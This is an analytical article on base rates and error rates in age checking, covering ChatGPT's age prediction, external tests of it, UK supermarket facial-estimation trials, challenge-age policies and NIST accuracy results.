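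Because the rollout covers personal plans, the prior should exclude people who use ChatGPT only through an employer. Pew's adult figure probably includes them. If they were a tenth of adult users, excluding them would raise the share of minors among American users from 9.7% to 10.7%.

An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Once someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account, which gradually changes the prior for the remaining accounts. If a service had 10% minors and a fifth of its adults verified their age, minors would make up 12.2% of the accounts the model still assessed.

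OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The number of adults this affects depends on the prior. If the cut-off were a 20% probability of being a minor, an account whose evidence favours neither group would get the adult version with a prior of 10%, but the teenage version with a prior of 25%. OpenAI has not published a cut-off, and it may use a separate rule for uncertain cases.

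### The 12% figure

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's plans for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text conversations. The newspaper said that OpenAI's age-prediction system was at one point classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure, along with an estimate that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week. Twelve percent of that number would be 12 million people. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will be foolproof.

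The second half of that reply is true of any classifier, but the first half is hard to check because Stewart and colleagues found no legal standard for error rates and OpenAI hasn't published its false alarm rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, who ended up in the teenage version after the January rollout. Those complaints confirm that false alarms happen but don't show how often.

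The meaning of the 12% miss rate also depends on whether it covers all minors or only those who claimed to be adults. A teenager who gives an honest age needs no prediction. Ofcom's surveys found that about 22% of British children with a social media profile had an adult age on at least one. Suppose the same proportion of ChatGPT's minors claimed to be adults and the system correctly classified all the others. A 12% miss rate among all minors would then mean missing 55% of those who lied. If the 12% covers only the minors who lied, the system misses far fewer of them. It is unclear from the press accounts which group the rate covers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says it was around 12% "at times", so it may have varied.

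The 100 million gives a second estimate of the prior. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January, which would make minors 12.5% of them. Common Sense Media notes that the company claimed over 1 billion by September, and the same number of teenagers would then be at most 10%. Both estimates are close to the American survey estimate, although they cover the whole world. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has explained how the 100 million was counted. If it came from the age-prediction model, it includes the model's errors.

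No later error rate appears to be public, but Common Sense Media has tested the system from outside. In August and September 2026, its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. In some chats they gave their age as 13, and ChatGPT correctly repeated it. The system did not move any of the accounts to ChatGPT for Teens.

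If a system with a 12% miss rate missed each account independently, it would miss all three in only about one in 600 tests. But the accounts weren't independent, since the same team used them in similar ways. They also had little of the long-term history that the model relies on, and adults working through a list of prompts may not use a chatbot at the times or in the patterns that teenagers do. The test therefore can't be used to estimate the miss rate for real teenagers, but it does suggest that a child who opens a new account with a false adult age could spend at least a week in the adult version, even after telling the chatbot how old they are.

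That result also suggests that the safer default applies in fewer cases than its description implies. The account was a week old and had little history, yet the stated age of 19 seems to have outweighed both the missing evidence and the conversations.

### Two pools of users

Age prediction divides users into an adult pool, which the service treats as adults, and a teenage pool, which it treats as minors. If 1,000 of a service's 10,000 users are minors and the system misses 12% of them, 120 minors end up in the adult pool and 880 in the teenage pool. If the system also correctly classifies 95% of the 9,000 adults, an invented figure because OpenAI hasn't published one, 8,550 adults end up in the adult pool and 450 in the teenage pool. The adult pool is then 1.4% minors, and about a third of the teenage pool is adults.

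| Share of minors overall | Adult pool: adults | Adult pool: minors | Minors in the adult pool | Teenage pool: minors | Teenage pool: adults | Adults in the teenage pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,215 | 36 | 0.4% | 264 | 485 | 65% |
| 10% | 8,550 | 120 | 1.4% | 880 | 450 | 34% |
| 25% | 7,125 | 300 | 4.0% | 2,200 | 375 | 15% |

The same system produces very different results on the three services. When 3% of users are minors, most people in the teenage pool are adults with a reason to complain. At 25%, slightly above the range for Character.AI, complaints would be rarer, but one in 25 users of the adult version would be a minor. An operator could report a 1.4% or 0.4% share of minors in the adult version as evidence of safety, although the system misses 12% of minors in every row.

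The first row could plausibly describe a real service. If 10% of users are minors and 22% of those minors claim to be adults, minors are only 2.4% of the declared adults. The system only has to predict ages for the declared adults, so most of the accounts it moves to the teenage pool could belong to adults, even when a tenth of all users are minors. This would be hard to see in the totals, because the teenage pool would also include the minors who gave their real age, and the model didn't have to identify them.

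The assumption that 95% of adults pass mainly affects the teenage pool. If 10% of users are minors, passing 99% of adults would cut the adults' share of that pool from 34% to 9%, while passing 90% would raise it to 51%. Minors would make up between 1.3% and 1.5% of the adult pool in either case.

Verification mainly corrects errors in the teenage pool, because an adult placed there who wants the full version can prove their age, while a minor in the adult pool has no reason to report the mistake. If 60% of the 450 misplaced adults in the 10% example verified their age, adults would fall from 34% to 17% of the teenage pool, but the 120 missed minors would remain in the adult pool. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads in teenage accounts, so it has a commercial reason, besides avoiding complaints, to limit false alarms.

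### What OpenAI has disclosed about its prior

OpenAI has not published the share of minors that its system assumes. Its January announcement, its help page and its launch post for ChatGPT for Teens also omit the model's error rates, the age mix of its training data and how its scores were calibrated. The company may not have chosen a number, and could be relying on the mix in its training data or on a share re-estimated from the scores.

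OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, but not how many teenagers there are or whether they include the ones who claim to be adults. OpenAI has also begun to publish tests of how its models answer under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but these tests don't measure whether the system recognised the user's age. The experts interviewed in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* all wanted extensive independent testing and more openness about how the safety mechanisms work.

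OpenAI could publish three figures without helping teenagers evade the system: how many accounts got the teenage version because of a stated age, how many got it because of a prediction, and how many in the second group later verified that they were adults. If 30% did, at least 30% of those predictions were wrong, and the true figure would be higher because some adults never verify their age. Estimating how many minors the system missed would still require an audit of accounts treated as adult.

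## The prior at retail checkouts

A shop usually has no account history to go on, but the customer is standing at the till. The shop has to judge a single attempt to buy an age-restricted product, such as a bottle of wine or a vape. The prior is therefore the share of minors among attempted purchases, including the attempts that staff refuse:

share of minors = (number of minors × attempts per minor) ÷ all attempts

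Since most minors never try, this share is normally well below their share of the population. It can still vary enormously within one shop. Here is an invented week at a convenience store near a school, with the last column again using a check whose likelihood ratio is 16:

| Purchases | Attempts by minors | Attempts by adults | Share of minors | Chance that a flagged customer is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
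| Alcohol, all week | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Vapes, all week | 20 | 380 | 5% | 46% |
| Vapes, weekdays from 3pm to 5pm | 12 | 48 | 20% | 80% |

A manager who applied the alcohol figure to after-school vape sales would understate the prior by a factor of 40. A motorway branch of the same chain might have hardly any customers who are minors at any hour.

An adult who buys alcohol for a 15-year-old counts as an adult in this calculation, because the check applies to the person at the till. A shop could have a prior of almost zero and still supply many of the neighbourhood's teenagers through adult buyers.

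### What logs, surveys and test purchases measure

Many shops keep a refusal log, in which staff note each sale they turn down. The log leaves out every minor who managed to buy something. It also includes young-looking adults who had no ID with them, and staff can't separate these from the minors, because anyone who could prove their age would have got the sale. Getting from refusals to attempts takes two more figures:

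attempts by minors = (refusals × proportion of refused customers who are minors) ÷ (1 − miss rate)

The miss rate is the proportion of under-age attempts that end in a sale. Suppose the store above logs 12 refused alcohol sales in a week, eight of them to minors, and staff miss 20% of minors. Minors then made 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 attempts, or 0.5% of the total. If staff miss 60%, minors made 20 attempts, or 1% of the total. So a rise in refusals could mean that more minors are trying to buy alcohol, or only that staff have become stricter.

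Some shops also record "Challenge 25" checks, in which staff ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. These records include customers who did have ID. If staff note the year of birth, the records also show the age distribution of young-looking adult customers, which is useful for the calculation below. The records omit minors who look 25 or older, because staff don't ask them for ID.

Surveys of teenagers can reach the minors whom staff missed, but a question about buying leaves out failed attempts, and a question about drinking or vaping includes products that came from friends and parents. Suppose 4% of the 1,000 teenagers in an area bought vapes from a shop last month, three times each, for a total of 120 purchases. If staff miss 40% of under-age attempts, there were 300 attempts. If adults made 9,000 attempts, all of them successful, minors made 3.2% of the attempts but only 1.3% of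 the purchases. The prior for a check at the till is the share of attempts, 3.2%.

In a test purchase, an inspector or the retailer sends a young volunteer to try to buy a restricted product. If 10 of 50 under-age volunteers succeed, the miss rate is 20%. That result would be the same whether minors made 0.1% or 20% of the shop's ordinary attempts, because the organisers chose the volunteers for their age. Test purchases therefore don't measure the share of minors, but they do provide the miss rate needed to interpret the refusal log.

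Even the miss rate may not apply to real customers. A volunteer who has to answer truthfully and carries no ID is easier to refuse than a 17-year-old with an older brother's driving licence. And if inspectors visit shops that people have complained about, the miss rate they measure will be too high for shops in general.

### The supermarket trials of 2022

Britain has tried facial age estimation at real checkouts. The Home Office and the Office for Product Safety and Standards ran nine trials in England in 2022, according to the Home Office's *Age verification technology in alcohol sales* (2021, later updated with the results). The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), an industry body whose members include Tesco, Asda and Aldi, gives the most detailed account of the supermarkets' part. RASG (2023) describes trials by four members in the first half of 2022, three at self-service checkouts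 and one at collection lockers in a car park.

All four used technology from Yoti, a British age-checking company. A camera photographed the customer, and software estimated their age. If the estimate was above the retailer's minimum, which was between 25 and 30, the sale went ahead. Otherwise a member of staff checked the customer's age, or in the shops the customer could use Yoti's digital ID app. Customers could also refuse the technology and go straight to a member of staff.

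About 99,800 people used the technology, hardly any of them through the app. They were roughly 46% of the customers who bought age-restricted products other than tobacco through these checkouts and lockers, which implies about 217,000 such customers in total.

RASG says the retailers identified no under-age sales among the 99,800, but it is unclear how anyone would have discovered a 17-year-old who passed. The software deleted each photo immediately, and customers who passed had no reason to show ID. Checks by staff may also partly explain this result, since the usual licensing condition on age checks remained in force throughout, according to *Age verification technology in alcohol sales* (2023), by the licensing law firm John Gaunt.

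Two of the retailers also ran test purchases with volunteers aged 18 and 19. One set the minimum age to 28 and made 20 attempts, and the other set it to 30 and made 30 attempts. The system rejected every volunteer. The volunteers were old enough to buy alcohol, so the tests measured whether the camera sends young adults to a member of staff, not whether the shops sell to minors. The number of attempts was also small. A system that wrongly passed 3% of such volunteers would have about an even chance of making no mistakes in 20 attempts.

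The trials are of almost no use for estimating the prior. RASG gives no breakdown of customers' ages, real or estimated. A count of the estimates by year of age, without photos, would have been enough to roughly reconstruct the age distribution with the EM method for ages in years. The 46% is also a share of completed purchases, so it leaves out anyone who gave up or was turned away.

Customers who used the cameras were probably older than those who avoided them. RASG thinks it reasonable to assume that people below the minimum age would choose a human check. If 1,000 of the 217,000 customers had been minors and 900 of them had avoided the cameras, minors would have been 0.1% of camera users and about 0.8% of the customers who went to staff. The cameras also couldn't assess anyone 1.5 metres tall or shorter, which excluded wheelchair users and presumably some of the youngest customers.

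### What British law now allows

RASG recommended that the government allow both digital proof of age and facial age estimation for alcohol sales. Ministers consulted on both in early 2024, according to *Alcohol licensing* (2024), but the new rules allow only digital proof. Since 15 September 2026, pubs, shops and other licensed premises in England and Wales have been allowed to accept it, for example by scanning a QR code on the customer's phone. The Home Office expects wide adoption to take time.

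*How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026), from the government's digital identity office, OfDIA, explains the limits. The seller must use a service on an official register, and staff can't rely on looking at the customer's screen. Age estimation can't be on the register, and licence holders may not use it for alcohol checks even as a test, so shops couldn't repeat the 2022 trials under these rules. Self-service checkouts can accept digital proof, but shops can't leave them completely unsupervised, because staff still have to stop sales to drunk customers and purchases on behalf of minors.

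A human estimate of age therefore remains the first step. Every licensed premises must have a policy of asking for ID from anyone who looks under 18, or under an older age set by the policy, most commonly 21 or 25 (TLT's *Digital age verification now in force* (2026)). A cashier who decides that a customer looks over 25 is estimating age, as the camera does, but the shop has probably never measured the cashier's error. Outside Britain, Yoti lists retail trials of age-estimation cameras in the United States and Estonia and pilots in Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic.

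### A customer who looks 20

Suppose a camera estimates that a customer is 20, and that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. In the age-by-age version of Bayes' rule from the first section, each possible age a gets the weight

(how common buyers aged a are) × exp(−(20 − a)²/18)

If every age from 14 to 30 is equally common among buyers, the exponential terms for ages 14 to 17 add up to 1.40 and those for 18 to 30 add up to 6.01. The chance that the customer is a minor is then 1.40 ÷ 7.41, or about 19%. If each age under 18 is a tenth as common as each adult age, the 1.40 becomes 0.14 and the chance falls to about 2.3%. If each is a hundredth as common, the chance is about 0.2%. Including buyers over 30 would make almost no difference to these results.

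Nearly all of the difference between 19% and 2.3% comes from the prior. Before the camera took a photo, the probability that one of these buyers was a minor was 24% in the first case and 3.0% in the second. An estimate of 20 lowers each probability by only about a quarter, because a 17-year-old is about as likely as a 23-year-old to get that estimate.

### How a challenge age helps

Few shops know whether minors are 24% or 3% of their young customers. A challenge age lets them make the decision without knowing. With a challenge age of 25, the customer who looks 20 has to show ID in both cases, and only people with an estimate of 25 or more can buy without it. The table applies three challenge ages to the same camera and the same buyers aged 14 to 30:

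| Challenge age | Minors who pass without ID | Adults aged 18 to 30 who must show ID | Minors among those who pass, all ages equally common | Minors among those who pass, minors a tenth as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 11% | 7.0% | 0.75% |
| 21 | 4.3% | 28% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 25 | 0.14% | 57% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The last two columns still differ by a factor of about ten in every row, but the absolute difference falls from more than six percentage points at a challenge age of 18 to less than a tenth of a point at 25. With a challenge age of 25, a retailer could therefore be badly wrong about the share of minors among its customers and still sell to few minors.

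With the threshold at 25, more than half of adults aged 18 to 30 have to show ID, including 99% of 18-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds. If minors are a tenth as common as adults of each age, about 95% of the people who must show ID are adults. An adult who has left their ID at home cannot make the purchase. The checks also take staff time, which is one reason retailers wanted the cameras. In the 2022 trials, RASG found that staff age checks increased at first, while customers learned the system, but fell over the period as a whole.

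The right challenge age also depends on the legal limit. If the limit is 21 instead of 18, as it is for alcohol in the United States, the challenge age has to be 28 instead of 25 to keep the same seven-year gap. More of the customers just under the limit may also try to buy, because 19- and 20-year-olds have their own money and look much like legal buyers.

### Error sizes in NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation on millions of official photographs. In its update of 6 November 2026, the best algorithm overall had an average error of 2.3 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* (2026). Two different algorithms had the lowest errors for 13- to 17-year-olds (1.45 years) and for adults aged 18 to 64 (2.6 years). These errors are smaller than the three to five years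 for teenagers in the 2024 tests that Lueks and colleagues cited. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three years averages 2.4 years in size, so the example above roughly matches the best current software.

However, a challenge age of 25 fails only when an algorithm makes a large mistake, and average errors don't show how often that happens. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* gives the proportion of 20-year-olds whom three leading algorithms placed at or above the challenge age. The last row shows what the normal distribution in the example predicts.

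| Algorithm | 20-year-olds who pass at 25 | 20-year-olds who pass at 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Regula-000 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| ROC-002 | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Yoti-004 | 16.4% | 3.7% |
| Normal error of three years | 4.8% | 0.4% |

The real algorithms pass about three times as many 20-year-olds as the example at a threshold of 25, and eight or nine times as many at 28, partly because they tend to overestimate young people's ages. Biometric Update found that the ROC and Yoti algorithms did this especially with teenagers. Adding two years to every teenager's estimate in the example would raise a 17-year-old's chance of passing at 25 from 0.4% to 2.3%. Kayee Hanaoka, who works on the tests at NIST, also warned that errors can be asymmetric (Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*).

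NIST also publishes a false positive rate for the Challenge 25 policy, meaning how often an algorithm accepts someone it should have stopped. In the first round in 2024, this ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on application photos, according to Biometric Update. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). If a shop's under-age customers passed at 1.7% instead of the example's 0.14%, they would make up about 1.2% of passing customers if all ages were equally common, and 0.12% if minors were a tenth as common. So the prior matters more with real algorithms than in the example, but much less than with a challenge age of 18.

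Errors also differ between groups of customers. On good-quality photos of people aged 14 to 30, Hanaoka reported average errors from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. If errors in both groups were normally distributed around the true age, a 17-year-old would pass a threshold of 25 about 0.02% of the time in the first group and 2.7% in the second. Two shops with the same camera and the same share of minors could therefore have very different miss rates.

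The age mix of a shop's customers affects which algorithm it should buy. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* reports that one algorithm, ROC-003, had an average error of 2.32 years when each age counted in proportion to its number of photos, but 3.26 years when all ages from 0 to 90 counted equally. A shop would do better to weight the results by its own customers' ages, with most of the weight on those near the age limit.

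NIST's four main photo collections consist of visa, application and border photos and police mugshots, none of which come from a shop. In the supermarket trials, sunlight and shop lighting caused more scans to fail, and two retailers had to suspend their trials for five weeks because of a configuration fault. A retailer therefore has to measure its camera's errors at its own tills.

### How the check changes who tries

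A shop's strictness affects its own prior, because minors who expect to be refused may not try to buy. A sign or a visible camera can lower the share of minors before anyone reaches the till, while a shop that teenagers know to be lax attracts them from elsewhere. Online enforcement also changes the share, but mainly by removing existing accounts.

Suppose two neighbouring shops each have 1,000 attempts a week to buy vapes, 30 of them by minors, and each misses 30% of the minors. Together they make 18 under-age sales. The first shop then installs a visible check that cuts its miss rate to 5%, and 20 of its 30 under-age attempts move to the second shop:

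| | Attempts by minors | Share of minors | Under-age sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shop, before | 30 | 3.0% | 9 |
| Second shop, before | 30 | 3.0% | 9 |
| First shop, after | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| Second shop, after | 50 | 4.9% | 15 |

The first shop has almost eliminated its under-age sales, but the total for the two shops has fallen only from 18 to 15.5. It would have fallen to 9.5 if the 20 minors who moved to the second shop had given up instead. The second shop's prior has risen by nearly two-thirds, although nothing about the shop has changed. A retailer should therefore estimate the share again when a neighbour changes its policy.

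Refusals can also increase the number of attempts. A 16-year-old refused at one shop may try two more the same evening. If each shop refuses 75% of minors, and every minor keeps trying until they succeed or have failed three times, 100 minors will make about 231 attempts. Surveys of teenagers should therefore ask how many times they tried, where, and whether they succeeded.

A shop that refuses nobody may have deterred minors or may be serving every minor who comes in, so deterrence makes a refusal log harder to interpret. Test purchases by underage volunteers can distinguish the two cases. If refusals fall after a shop installs a visible check and staff still turn away nearly all the volunteers, minors are probably staying away. If most of the volunteers manage to buy, the log is short because the check is failing.
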